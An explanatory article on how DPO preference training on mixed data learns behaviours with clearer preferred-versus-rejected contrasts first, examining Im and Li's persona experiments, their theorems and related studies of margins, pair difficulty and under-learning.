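# How training on mixed preference data favours easily distinguished behaviours over subtle ones

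## Preference training on mixed data and what makes a behaviour easy to distinguish

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect prompts with two responses each, have people or another model mark the better response, and then train the model to favour the better ones. A single dataset usually teaches several behaviours at once.

Suppose a preference dataset teaches two behaviours. In half of the pairs, the user asks for something dangerous, such as instructions for a pipe bomb. The preferred response begins "I can't help with that" and the rejected one begins "Sure, here are the steps", so they differ from the first word. The other half teaches calibrated confidence, which means sounding only as sure as the evidence allows. In one of these pairs, the user asks when an obscure composer was born. The preferred response, "In 1741, I think, but I'm not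 certain", differs from the rejected one, "In 1741", only in the phrase that expresses uncertainty.

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, argued that a model trained on mixed preference data first learns the behaviours whose preferred and rejected examples are easiest to tell apart. Behaviours with a subtler contrast may be neglected as a result, even when they matter more.

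The evidence offered for this claim comes from a narrower task, in which training loss fell faster for clearer personas. Whether the claim carries over to refusals and hedges depends on what the training method rewards and on what "easy to tell apart" means.

### From pairs to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, explains such choices by supposing that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The chance that a judge prefers $y_w$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

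$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 10 and 9.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which pushes the winner's score above the loser's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty, scaled by a constant $\beta$, for drifting from the original model.

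Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. The best solution to that reinforcement-learning problem has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning the formula round gives the score in terms of the model itself:

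$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the trained model's probability of response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the starting model's, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the reward margin $m$, and the DPO loss is an average over all $N$ pairs:

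$$m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right], \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(m_i).$$

Here is the composer pair with invented numbers, natural logarithms and $\beta = 0.1$. Runs A and B are two ways training might go.

| | Log-probability of hedged answer (preferred) | Log-probability of flat answer (rejected) | Reward margin | Loss |
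|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −14 | −6 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After run A | −11 | −8 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| After run B | −17 | −14 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

In run A the hedged answer gains 3 and the flat answer loses 2. The difference of 5, times 0.1, gives a margin of 0.5. $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, so the loss, $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, is about 0.474. The model has improved, but it still gives the flat answer about twenty times ($e^3$) the probability of the hedged one. A positive margin means the model has moved in the right direction from where it started, but it may still behave badly.

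Run B has the same margin and the same loss, but the hedged answer has become twenty times less likely than it was at the start, and the flat answer has fallen even further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred response loses probability while the loss goes down. The lost probability has to go to some third response, which may be harmless or worse than either response in the pair.

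### What the loss leaves out

Sort the pairs by behaviour and the average splits into parts. If the mixture holds $n_k$ pairs for behaviour $k$, and $L_k$ is the average loss on those pairs, then

$$L = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} L_k.$$

Standard DPO weights a behaviour only by its share of the dataset. With 9,000 refusal pairs and 1,000 confidence pairs, refusal makes up nine tenths of the terms in the loss, even if the developer thinks calibrated confidence is more important. Developers can adjust for importance by changing the shares or multiplying some terms by a chosen weight. The standard loss for training a reward model has the same form, so it also weights behaviours only by their share of the data.

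The labels lose information too. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset behind much of the later evidence. It contains 63,967 instructions, each with responses from four models. GPT-4 scored the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (which includes expressing uncertainty) and helpfulness. The widely used "binarized" version reduces the data to pairs of responses, and *DCRM* (2025) notes that the two responses in each pair come from different models.

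Cui and colleagues averaged the four aspects into a single score for one of their reward models. Suppose one answer scores 2 for honesty and 5 on the other three aspects, while another scores 4 on all four. The averages are 4.25 and 4, so the less honest answer wins, and a pair built from those averages would train against calibrated confidence. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue more generally that a comparison doesn't record why a judge preferred a response, which may be because it was more truthful, more cautious, more polite or simply shorter.

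If importance does not set the order of learning, the gradient, which gives the direction and size of each training step, shows what does. Rafailov and colleagues found that each pair trains the model to make $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. Every margin $m$ is zero at the start, so every pair begins with the same weight, one half. Any difference between pairs at that point comes from the rest of the gradient.

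*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which a vector of features describes each response. The update from a pair points along $\delta$, the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's, so a first step of size $\eta$ on one pair alone raises that pair's margin by $\eta\beta^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2/2$. Doubling the distance between the two responses therefore quadruples the gain from the first step. In a mixture, the updates from all pairs add together, so a pair's progress also depends on whether the other pairs' updates point the same way.

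A pair's weight shrinks as its margin grows, which counteracts the bias towards easily distinguished behaviours by leaving relatively more of each step to pairs with smaller margins. The weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.05 at a margin of 3. In practice this effect may come late, though. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, count a pair as learned once its margin stays above 0.4, and at that margin the weight is still 0.40.

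### Measures of "easy to distinguish"

To measure what they call preference distinguishability, Im and Li take the vector that the model's last hidden layer produces for each example. They average these vectors separately over a behaviour's positive and negative examples, then compute the distance between the two averages, $\lVert\mu_+ - \mu_-\rVert$.

In Im and Li's experiments, the prompt contains a statement, the model has to say whether it would make that statement, and the two responses are always "Yes" and "No". The distance is therefore between statements that fit a persona and statements that do not, rather than between the two responses in a pair. In the opening mixture, the contrast is between the responses, so applying the claim there is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

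A behaviour can also be hard to distinguish when its preference pairs differ in opposite directions. Refusal pairs all favour not complying, but pairs for calibrated confidence favour a hedge about an obscure composer and a plain answer about the capital of France. These differences can cancel when averaged, so the preferred and rejected responses may be nearly the same on average even when the two responses in each pair are far apart.

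Other studies measure how similar the two responses in each pair are. Razin and colleagues sum the hidden vectors over the tokens of each response to get $h_+$ for the preferred response and $h_-$ for the rejected one. They then compute $\langle h_+, h_-\rangle - \lVert h_+\rVert^2$, which is higher when the responses are more similar. *Mind the Gap* (2026) uses either edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, or the distance between embeddings, which are vectors meant to capture a text's meaning. *Mind the Gap* proposes requiring a smaller margin for pairs whose responses are nearly identical.

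*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the score gap as a judge's rating of the preferred response minus its rating of the rejected one, and treats a small gap as a sign of a hard pair. About half the pairs in UltraFeedback have a gap below 1.0, so many count as hard. In one easy pair, the preferred response explains that cats do not lay eggs (rated 9), while the rejected one says how long the egg takes to hatch (rated 1). In one hard pair, about whether several people can play a certain video game together, the preferred response says "True" and adds a confidence of 95%, while the rejected one agrees at greater length without giving a figure. Both score 7, so the ratings give no sign that the judge valued the stated confidence.

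The DPO loss does not include the score gap either, so a pair rated 9 against 1 enters the formula the same way as a pair rated 8 against 7.5. A wide gap can speed up learning only indirectly, for instance because the responses differ more in their text or because the label is more likely to be right.

Other measures are based on how late or how badly the model fits a pair. Gao and colleagues record the training step from which a held-out pair stays learned. As a substitute that needs less compute, they train on half of the data and compute the validation DPO loss on each pair in the other half. These are the most direct measures of difficulty, but they cannot test Im and Li's claim, because if "easy" means "learned early", easy behaviours come first by definition. Testing the claim requires a measure fixed before training starts, such as the distance between representations.

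These measures can disagree. Two solutions to a sum may differ only in the last digit, which makes one right and the other wrong, so the edit distance is tiny but the score gap is large. Very different answers can also get the same score. In Pang and colleagues' examples, one model, when asked how it has been, explains that it has no feelings, while another says it is doing well, and GPT-4 gave both answers a 7.

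Gao and colleagues sorted preference pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by validation loss, then compared the groups' score gaps using ratings from GPT-4 and from a separate reward model. Difficult pairs tended towards negative gaps, meaning that the judge preferred the response marked as rejected, but the three groups overlapped so heavily that the gap was a poor guide to difficulty. *Less is More* (2025) likewise found only a weak correlation between an outside reward model's margins and those of a DPO-trained model, although the margins of a 1-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter model agreed closely.

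Pang and colleagues report that score gap and validation loss are correlated. They describe the correlation as positive, which is odd, because easy pairs have a low loss and should have a large score gap, so the correlation should be negative if the two measures agree. They also found that pairs with larger score gaps tended to have smaller embedding distances, which they call counter-intuitive and suspect is due to the embedding model. They may be right, but embedding distance measures differences in wording and topic, which need not correlate with differences in quality.

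Researchers could agree on how to measure ease and still disagree about which pairs are worth training on. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) describes a pair with a large margin under both an outside reward model and the language model itself. One common selection rule keeps the pair because the preference is clear, and another drops it because the model has already learned the preference. So a reader interpreting results for "hard pairs" first needs to know which measure the study used to classify them as hard.

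### Later, too little, or worse

"Neglect" of a subtle behaviour can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

A behaviour is learned later if it improves more slowly than the others but catches up. Showing this requires measuring the margin or accuracy for each behaviour at several points in training, on pairs the model has not trained on. Calibrated confidence, for example, would trail refusal on these measurements and then catch up. If training runs long enough, the delay does not affect how well the behaviour is learned in the end.

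A behaviour is under-learned if it still falls short when training stops. Im and Li train for a single pass through the data in their main experiments, as do Gao and colleagues, so a delay in learning could easily become a shortfall. If a model learns calibrated confidence less well than refusal, the mixture may not be the cause, because calibrated confidence may simply be hard to learn. Testing this requires a comparison with the same starting model trained on the confidence pairs alone, for the same number of steps on those pairs. If that model learns calibrated confidence better, the mixture caused at least part of the shortfall.

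*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), a study of DPO in successive stages, shows one way to detect whether training has left a behaviour worse than it began. It keeps the original base model as a fixed reference, so a margin of zero and a preference accuracy of 0.5 mean no change. A negative average margin on held-out pairs means the behaviour is worse than it was in the base model.

Margins can miss damage, however, as run B showed. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) counts a preference as correctly learned when its margin is above zero, and run B meets that standard even though the hedged answer has almost disappeared. Checking what the model writes can reveal such damage. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal was the behaviour with the obvious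 contrast in the opening example, but in this case the drop arose where the preferred and rejected responses had similar representations.

Many studies of hard pairs instead report a single overall score, most often from AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares those answers with its own to produce a win rate. Because GPT-4 Turbo favours long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a version that estimates the win rate at equal length. When one model was asked for brief or detailed answers, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

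Neither version scores behaviours separately, so a model could gain several points on AlpacaEval 2 without the win rate showing that its answers about obscure composers had become more overconfident.

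## The persona experiments: clearer behaviours are learned faster

Im and Li (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2024) used a much simpler task than writing answers, which let them obtain a separate learning curve for each behaviour.

Im and Li used a set of persona statements that Anthropic released in 2022. A persona can be a personality trait, a belief or a goal, such as agreeableness, Buddhism or a wish not to have one's memory erased. Each persona has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that do not. For example, "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect" fits agreeableness, and "I tend to enjoy getting into confrontations and arguments with others" does not. They put each statement after the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" and used DPO to train the model to answer "Yes" to the fitting statements and "No" to the rest, so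 the model was learning to sort statements into two groups.

The main model was Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. Im and Li first trained only its output layer, the matrix that turns the last hidden vector into a score, called a logit, for each word that could come next. Because the rest of the network was frozen, each statement kept the same hidden vector, and the distance between a persona's two averages stayed constant. They then repeated the experiments, training all the weights for one epoch (a single pass through the data) with $\beta = 0.01$.

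### Five behaviours trained one at a time

Im and Li picked five personas and ranked them by preference distinguishability. From least to most distinguishable, they were:

1. "subscribes to average utilitarianism" (the view that the best outcome has the highest average wellbeing)
2. "okay with building an AI with different goals to accomplish its task"
3. "optionality increasing"
4. "desire to not have memory erased"
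5. "subscribes to Buddhism"

The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each persona. When they trained only the output layer, the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable personas. For these personas, the weights also moved further from their starting values, at a roughly constant rate per step.

This frozen-network result is the cleanest evidence in the paper. The five personas differ in many ways, and a model's pretraining data probably contains far more about Buddhism than about average utilitarianism. But the output layer receives only the hidden vectors, so familiarity can affect its training only through how those vectors are arranged. That arrangement includes both the spread within each group and the distance between the averages, and five personas are too few to separate their effects.

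The same pattern appeared when Im and Li trained all the weights. It held for the loss on test statements too, so the model was not just memorising the clearer personas faster. It also held at $\beta = 0.001$, 0.1 and 1, although at $\beta = 1$ the loss oscillated so much that they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten. They found a similar result on five personas with Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer.

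A later paper, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025), gives actual distances for two personas, measured in three of Meta's newer models. The personas were a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between agents that cannot communicate and instead act on predictions of each other.

| Model | Distance, "desire to remove safety precautions" | Distance, "willingness to make acausal trades" |
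|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.33 | 10.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.09 | 18.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.21 | 19.46 |

Every row uses the same statements, so distinguishability depends on the model as well as the data. A developer who wanted to predict the order in which a model learns behaviours would have to measure distances in that model before training it.

The 2025 experiments tested robustness to wrong labels rather than learning speed. Im and Li swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of the training pairs, from none to half, trained for two epochs and averaged the test accuracy over ten runs. Accuracy on the safety-precautions persona started to decline steadily at a lower share of wrong labels than accuracy on the acausal-trade persona. In real preference data, a model may therefore learn a behaviour with a subtle contrast more slowly and also lose more accuracy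 on it when labels are wrong.

### The first update on a mixture

When one model trains on several personas at once, the mathematics of the first step is short enough to give in full.

Write $g(x)$ for the hidden vector of statement $x$. The output layer has one row of weights for "Yes" and one for "No", and the logit of each answer is the dot product of its row with $g(x)$. Let $u$ be the change in the "Yes" row since the start of training, minus the change in the "No" row. The term that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the reward margin becomes

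$$m(x) = \begin{cases} \;\;\,\beta\, u\cdot g(x) & \text{if "Yes" is the preferred answer,}\\ -\beta\, u\cdot g(x) & \text{if "No" is the preferred answer.}\end{cases}$$

At the start every pair has the same weight, one half. A fitting statement pushes $u$ in the direction of its own hidden vector, and a non-fitting statement pushes $u$ in the opposite direction. Half of the statements for each persona are of each kind, so persona $k$ as a whole pushes $u$ along the difference between its two averages:

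$$b_k = \hat\mu_+^{\,k} - \hat\mu_-^{\,k}.$$

The length of $b_k$ is the persona's preference distinguishability, estimated from the training data. If the mixture holds $K$ personas with equally many statements, their pushes average out, and a first step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\bar b = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k, \qquad u = \frac{\eta\beta}{2}\,\bar b.$$

To see what persona $k$ gains, average its margins after this step. The fitting half contributes $\beta\,u\cdot\hat\mu_+^{\,k}$ and the other half $-\beta\,u\cdot\hat\mu_-^{\,k}$, so

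$$\text{average margin of } k = \frac{\beta}{2}\,u\cdot b_k = \frac{\eta\beta^2}{4}\;\bar b\cdot b_k.$$

The factor in front is the same for every persona. The dot product $\bar b\cdot b_k$ therefore decides which persona gains most.

In an invented example, two personas have two-dimensional difference vectors $b_1 = (4,0)$ and $b_2 = (0,1)$, with mean $\bar b = (2, 0.5)$. The dot product with the mean is $2\times4 = 8$ for the first persona and $0.5\times1 = 0.5$ for the second. The clearer persona has four times the distance but makes sixteen times the progress, because it contributes four times as much to the update and its margin is four times as sensitive to a change in its own direction.

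Im and Li turn the dot product into a score that they call the priority level:

$$P_k = \frac{\bar b\cdot b_k}{\lVert\bar b\rVert\,\lVert b_*\rVert},$$

where $b_*$ is the longest difference vector in the mixture. In the example $\lVert\bar b\rVert$ is about 2.06 and $\lVert b_*\rVert$ is 4, so the priority levels are about 0.97 and 0.06. The denominator is the same for the whole mixture, which preserves the ratio of sixteen and keeps every level at or below 1. A persona trained alone always has a priority level of exactly 1, however faint its contrast, so the score can rank behaviours within one mixture but cannot compare speeds between mixtures.

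The example also shows that mixing the personas may contribute little to the gap between them. If each persona were trained alone, the dot products would be $4\times4=16$ and $1\times1=1$, the same ratio as in the mixture. Mixing halves both gains because each persona supplies only half of the data, but the subtler persona would be learned more slowly even without mixing.

Personas affect each other when their difference vectors are not perpendicular. Add a third one and the order can depart from the order of distances:

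| Persona | Difference vector | Distance | Dot product with the mean, (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 8 |
| B | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| C | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |

C has the smallest distance but gains more than B, because A pushes the weights in a direction that also helps C. Im and Li note that the angles matter as well as the distances. "The clearest behaviour comes first" is therefore a simplification of their formula, and it works best when the behaviours are mostly unrelated. If two difference vectors point in opposing directions, a behaviour's dot product can be negative, and the first step then weakens that behaviour.

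Unequal amounts of data also change the mean, because each $b_k$ is weighted by its share of the data. With $b_1$ and $b_2$ as above, the second persona would need sixteen times as many statements as the first for both to gain equally from the first step.

### Pairs with large and small priority gaps

To test the formula, Im and Li trained Llama-2-7B on two personas at a time and plotted the training loss for each persona separately. The personas "acts like it wants to help humans but does not care about that" and "risk seeking" had a large gap in priority level, while "desire to influence world" and "subscribes to Islam" had a small one.

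In the pair with the large gap, the loss fell clearly faster for the persona with the higher priority, while in the pair with the small gap, the two loss curves stayed close together. Im and Li found the same contrast whether they trained the output layer alone or the whole model. The whole-model result matters because the derivation covers only one update to one layer, and does not guarantee the same order once training also changes the hidden vectors.

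On Mistral-7B, Im and Li used different pairs of behaviours. Both pairs included "desire to cooperate with different AIs to achieve its goals". The gap was large in one pair and small in the other, where the other behaviour was "has strong aesthetic preferences". The curves again separated for the pair with the large gap, and nearly coincided for most of training for the pair with the small gap.

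That makes four pairs, two for each model. They fit the formula, but without separate runs on the same personas they don't show that the mixture slowed anything down. None of the four personas in the Llama-2 pairs was among the five trained singly. The formula would also predict a large gap between the curves of two unrelated personas if their curves would be just as far apart in separate runs.

### What the theorems guarantee

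The first-step result is exact but covers only that step. Im and Li also prove three theorems about longer stretches of training, all for a single behaviour and with only the output layer being trained. Here, $D$ is the distance $\lVert\mu_+ - \mu_-\rVert$ and $d$ is the number of coordinates in a hidden vector, which is 4,096 in Llama-2-7B. All three theorems hold with probability approaching 1 as $d$ and the number of examples grow.

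Theorem 4.1 concerns how far the output layer $W$ can move in $t$ steps. If the hidden vectors are not too long or too widely scattered, then

$$\lVert W(t) - W(0)\rVert \le 6\,\beta\eta\, t\, D.$$

The paper writes $D$ as a power of $d$ and rescales $\beta$, but the content is the same. Im and Li read the bound as showing that more distinguishable behaviours allow faster change. Because it is an upper bound, the theorem taken alone doesn't guarantee faster change, and is compatible with a clear behaviour that barely moves the weights.

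A bound in the other direction appears inside the proof of Theorem 4.2. There the "Yes" row of the output layer changes by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{16}\,\beta\eta\, t\, D.$$

This requires a stricter condition, that each group of vectors clusters tightly around its average, and it holds only for a limited number of steps. Together, the two bounds tie the speed of the weights to the distance, but only loosely, because the constants 6 and 1/16 differ by a factor of 96. The bounds guarantee that one behaviour moves the weights more than another only if their distances differ by tens of times. In the 2025 measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, the distances differed by a factor of 3.6. The order in the weight plots is therefore an experimental finding that the theorems make plausible but do not prove.

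Theorem 4.2 turns from the amount of movement to its direction. The model answers "Yes" to a statement when the "Yes" row minus the "No" row has a larger dot product with its hidden vector than zero. That difference between the rows is the decision boundary, and a good direction for it is $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. Let $\phi_t$ be the cosine of the angle between the boundary and this direction after $t$ steps, so that 1 means perfect agreement. Then

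$$\phi_t \;\ge\; \phi_0 + \frac{(1 - \phi_0 - 13\,d^{-v})\;\beta\eta\, t\, D}{8\lVert W_B\rVert + C},$$

where $W_B$ is the boundary before training, $C$ does not depend on $t$, and a larger $v$ means a tighter cluster. The guaranteed improvement grows with the number of steps, at a rate proportional to the distance.

The theorem's conditions are narrow at realistic sizes. They require $d^{-v}$ to be at most 1/16 and $D$ to be at most $d^{1/2 - v}$, so with $d = 4096$ the distance $D$ can be at most 4. Im and Li later measured two distances on Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden vectors also have 4096 coordinates, and both exceed 4. The scale may differ in other models, but a theorem about clear contrasts gives limited support to experiments with large distances if it applies only to small ones.

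Theorem 4.3 is about accuracy. Suppose that at least $p$ per cent of the statements lie on the correct side of the ideal boundary with room to spare, meaning that their hidden vectors extend at least a length $M$ in the correct direction along $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. Then the trained model should classify at least $p$ per cent correctly after

$$t = \frac{1}{72\,c\,\beta^2\eta\, d^{1/2+v}\, D}$$

steps, where $c$ is a constant in the bound on the vectors' length. With the other quantities fixed, a behaviour with twice the distance needs half as many steps. On this account a subtle behaviour is learned later but does get learned.

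The required length $M$ undermines the guarantee, however. The proof requires $M \ge R/S$, where $R$ is its upper limit on the length of any hidden vector and $S$ is the guaranteed cosine from Theorem 4.2, and the final formula for $M$ is at least as demanding. Because $S$ is less than 1, $R/S$ is greater than $R$, but a vector of length at most $R$ cannot extend further than $R$ in any direction. No statement can meet the condition, so the theorem as stated guarantees nothing. The flaw looks repairable, because an earlier line of the proof requires only that the vector extend $\lVert g(x)\rVert\sqrt{1-S^2}/S$ in the correct direction, which is about 48% of its length when $S = 0.9$. A version built on that line would still need a high cosine to be useful.

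### Separation grows during training

The distances stay fixed when only the output layer is trained, but they change when all the weights are trained. Im and Li plotted the hidden vectors before and after full training and found that the two groups of statements generally moved further apart, and that each group became more compact relative to the distance between them. They saw this at every value of $\beta$ they tried, and also on Mistral-7B. The initial distances can therefore predict which behaviours are learned faster at first, but later learning depends on the changed distances.

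Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, found a similar change in ordinary preference data. The distance between the average hidden vectors of preferred and rejected responses was up to 40% larger in models that had gone through instruction and preference training than in models fresh from pretraining. Despite the larger distance, the two groups still mostly overlapped, and a simple linear classifier could tell preferred from rejected responses about equally well before and after this training.

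In one dataset, PRISM, which records the preferences of people from many countries and backgrounds, Galatolo and Beloucif found that the separation they saw in a pretrained model was much weaker or absent in its aligned version. They suggest that aligning a model to one set of preferences leaves it less able to recognise a different set. If so, preference training increases the separation for the preferences in its data and may reduce it for others.

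Im and Li drew a safety lesson from the growing separation. If clearer contrasts are faster to learn, a model that has just learned a behaviour should also learn its opposite quickly. They reversed all the labels, so that "No" became the preferred answer to the fitting statements, and trained both the original Llama-2-7B and a copy that had already been through DPO. The copy's loss fell faster for both average utilitarianism and Buddhism.

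They repeated the comparison on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about helpful and harmless replies, and again the already aligned model learned the reversed labels faster. Within the first 100 steps, the margin by which it favoured the originally preferred replies had fallen to about its level before alignment. The result fits the theory, but the two starting models differ in more than separation, so the result does not show that separation caused the faster learning.

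### From yes-or-no answers to free text

The persona task differs from the opening example, which mixed refusals and calibrated confidence, in ways that affect the derivation.

*On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024), a version of the paper also titled *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, gives an equation for the margins that covers later steps as well as the first. In it, one example's influence on another is the product of two overlaps, one between their answers and one between the hidden vectors of their prompts. Persona examples always overlap fully in their answers because the choice is always between "Yes" and "No". But a refusal pair mostly changes the probability of phrases such as "I can't help", while a hedging pair changes the probability of "I think", so two such behaviours may hardly affect each other through the output layer.

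The even split between "Yes" and "No" greatly reduces the first-step gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden vectors of persona statements have an average length of about 140, and almost all of that length is common to every statement. The average vector of each group is roughly 133 long, while the averages of two opposing groups are only 5 or 18 apart, depending on the persona. The common part cancels in the persona task because half of the statements push along it and half push against it. If "Yes" were the right answer to every statement, nothing would cancel, and the same derivation gives a first-step gain more than two hundred times larger than even the clearer persona's.

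Refusal pairs can resemble that one-sided case, since a dataset may contain only dangerous requests, all with a refusal as the preferred response. A model could then learn refusal very quickly without telling prompts apart, because the same kind of answer is always preferred. That speed would have little to do with distinguishability, so it would not be evidence for Im and Li's mechanism. Adding harmless requests that the model should answer could slow the learning considerably. Calibrated confidence is closer to the persona task, because whether the model should hedge depends on the question. The prediction for this mixture is still that refusal is learned first.

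Im and Li warn that DPO "may harm the less distinguishable yet important" behaviours, and they suggest that training could favour some political views or beliefs over others. However, their experiments do not rank the personas by importance. For the pairs of personas, they report training loss, which shows only that one persona is learned more slowly than another. They did not continue training to see whether the slower persona caught up, nor did they show that an important behaviour was still missing when training ended. Their theory covers only DPO; they expect a similar effect in reinforcement learning but do not show it.

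### Later evidence

No independent group appears to have rerun the persona experiments. The 2025 paper uses the same statements with newer models, but it has the same two authors. It also trains each behaviour separately, so it provides no new evidence about mixtures.

The closest result from other researchers, on a different kind of data, is in *What Do LLMs Learn First?* (Li, Wang and Zhao, 2026). The paper separates two sources of difficulty in DPO training, prompts that are hard to understand and responses that are hard to choose between. Skills for handling the first developed rapidly early in training, while skills for handling the second emerged more gradually. This agrees with Im and Li in that learning was slower when the contrast between responses was fainter. But Li, Wang and Zhao sort by type of difficulty, not by behaviour, so the slow group could contain close calls about refusing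 as well as hedging.

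## When learning later becomes learning too little

If a slow behaviour eventually catches up, the order of learning matters little. The persona experiments stopped too early to show whether it does, which depends on how reward margins change during the rest of training.

### How each pair's margin changes

The equation for later steps comes from *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li's second paper, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published in 2025. The equation covers one-word answers and training of the output layer alone, and it treats the many small steps of training as one continuous motion. With the learning rate absorbed into the time $t$, the margin of pair $j$ changes at the rate

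$$\frac{dm_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-m_i)\;a_{ij}\;g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j).$$

Every pair $i$ in the dataset contributes one term. The factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ is the pair's weight, which shrinks as its margin grows. The number $a_{ij}$ is 2 if the two pairs have the same preferred word and the same rejected word, −2 if those words are swapped, and 0 if the pairs have no words in common. The dot product compares the hidden vectors of the two prompts. When these vectors are similar, training on one pair raises the other's margin if their preferred answers agree and lowers it if they are opposed.

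The equation is exact in this setting. For longer answers, Im and Li derive a similar token-by-token version with several extra terms, but they prove no guarantee from it. When the whole network trains, similarity between hidden vectors is no longer enough to determine how one example affects another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, gives the general formula, which depends on how similar the examples' gradients are across all the weights. Those similarities change during training, so calculations that hold them fixed are idealised.

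### More values in one dataset

Im and Li use the equation to ask what happens as a dataset covers more values, counting each persona as one value. For $K$ values, each with $Q$ fitting and $Q$ non-fitting statements, they prove that, with high probability, every training margin grows at a rate between $\beta^2/(8K)$ and $5\beta^2/K$ until the time $K\log 3/(5\beta^2)$. At that point every margin lies between 0.027 and $\log 3$ (about 1.10).

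By these bounds, doubling the number of values about doubles the time needed to learn them, largely because each value makes up a smaller share of the data. A single pass through the larger dataset also takes twice as many steps at the same batch size, which offsets the slowdown.

The theorem guarantees that every margin becomes positive, but one value's margin could still be forty times another's. It also doesn't explain why a particular value would be learned slowly, because it assumes that all values are equally distinguishable and that their difference vectors are at least nearly perpendicular. The assumption about perpendicular vectors fits the persona data. On Llama-3.1-8B, Im and Li found that the average cosine similarity between different personas was close to zero after they subtracted the component common to all statements. The data fit another condition less well, because the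 proof lets each value share an answer word with at most four others, and all personas share "Yes" and "No".

The bound on the error rate for new statements is $2KQ^2e^{-cQ}$, where $K$ is the number of values, $Q$ is the number of statements per value and $c$ is a constant. The bound grows linearly with $K$ but shrinks exponentially with $Q$, so the number of statements needed per value grows only with the logarithm of $K$. Going from 10 values to 100 adds roughly as many statements per value as going from 1 to 10.

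To test the theory, Im and Li trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly chosen personas, keeping a tenth of the statements for testing. On Llama-3.1-8B, margins grew more slowly with more personas, both when they trained the output layer alone and when they trained all the weights. For two other models, they report these results at the end of full training:

| Number of personas | Mistral-7B: test error | Mistral-7B: training margin | Qwen3-8B: test error | Qwen3-8B: training margin |
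|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.99 | 0.0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.87 | 2.7% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.85 | 9.8% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 1.73 | 18.3% | 0.23 |

In all three models, a linear fit to the number of personas explains at least 95% of the variation in test error. Models trained on the larger mixtures had clearly learned too little when training stopped, but the number of personas may not be the only cause. The single-persona run used "subscribes to rule utilitarianism", which none of the runs with two, four or eight personas included, so the larger mixtures may also have contained harder personas. The errors are also averages across personas, so an error of 18.3% on eight personas could be spread evenly or come mostly from one or two that the model had barely learned.

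### Two unrelated behaviours

A smaller calculation separates a clear behaviour from a subtle one. Take the invented difference vectors $(4,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from the earlier mixture, and assume that all pairs for one behaviour have the same margin. The vectors are perpendicular, so the behaviours do not affect each other. With time rescaled to absorb the remaining constants, Im and Li's equation becomes

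$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k\,\sigma(-m) = \frac{k}{1+e^{m}},$$

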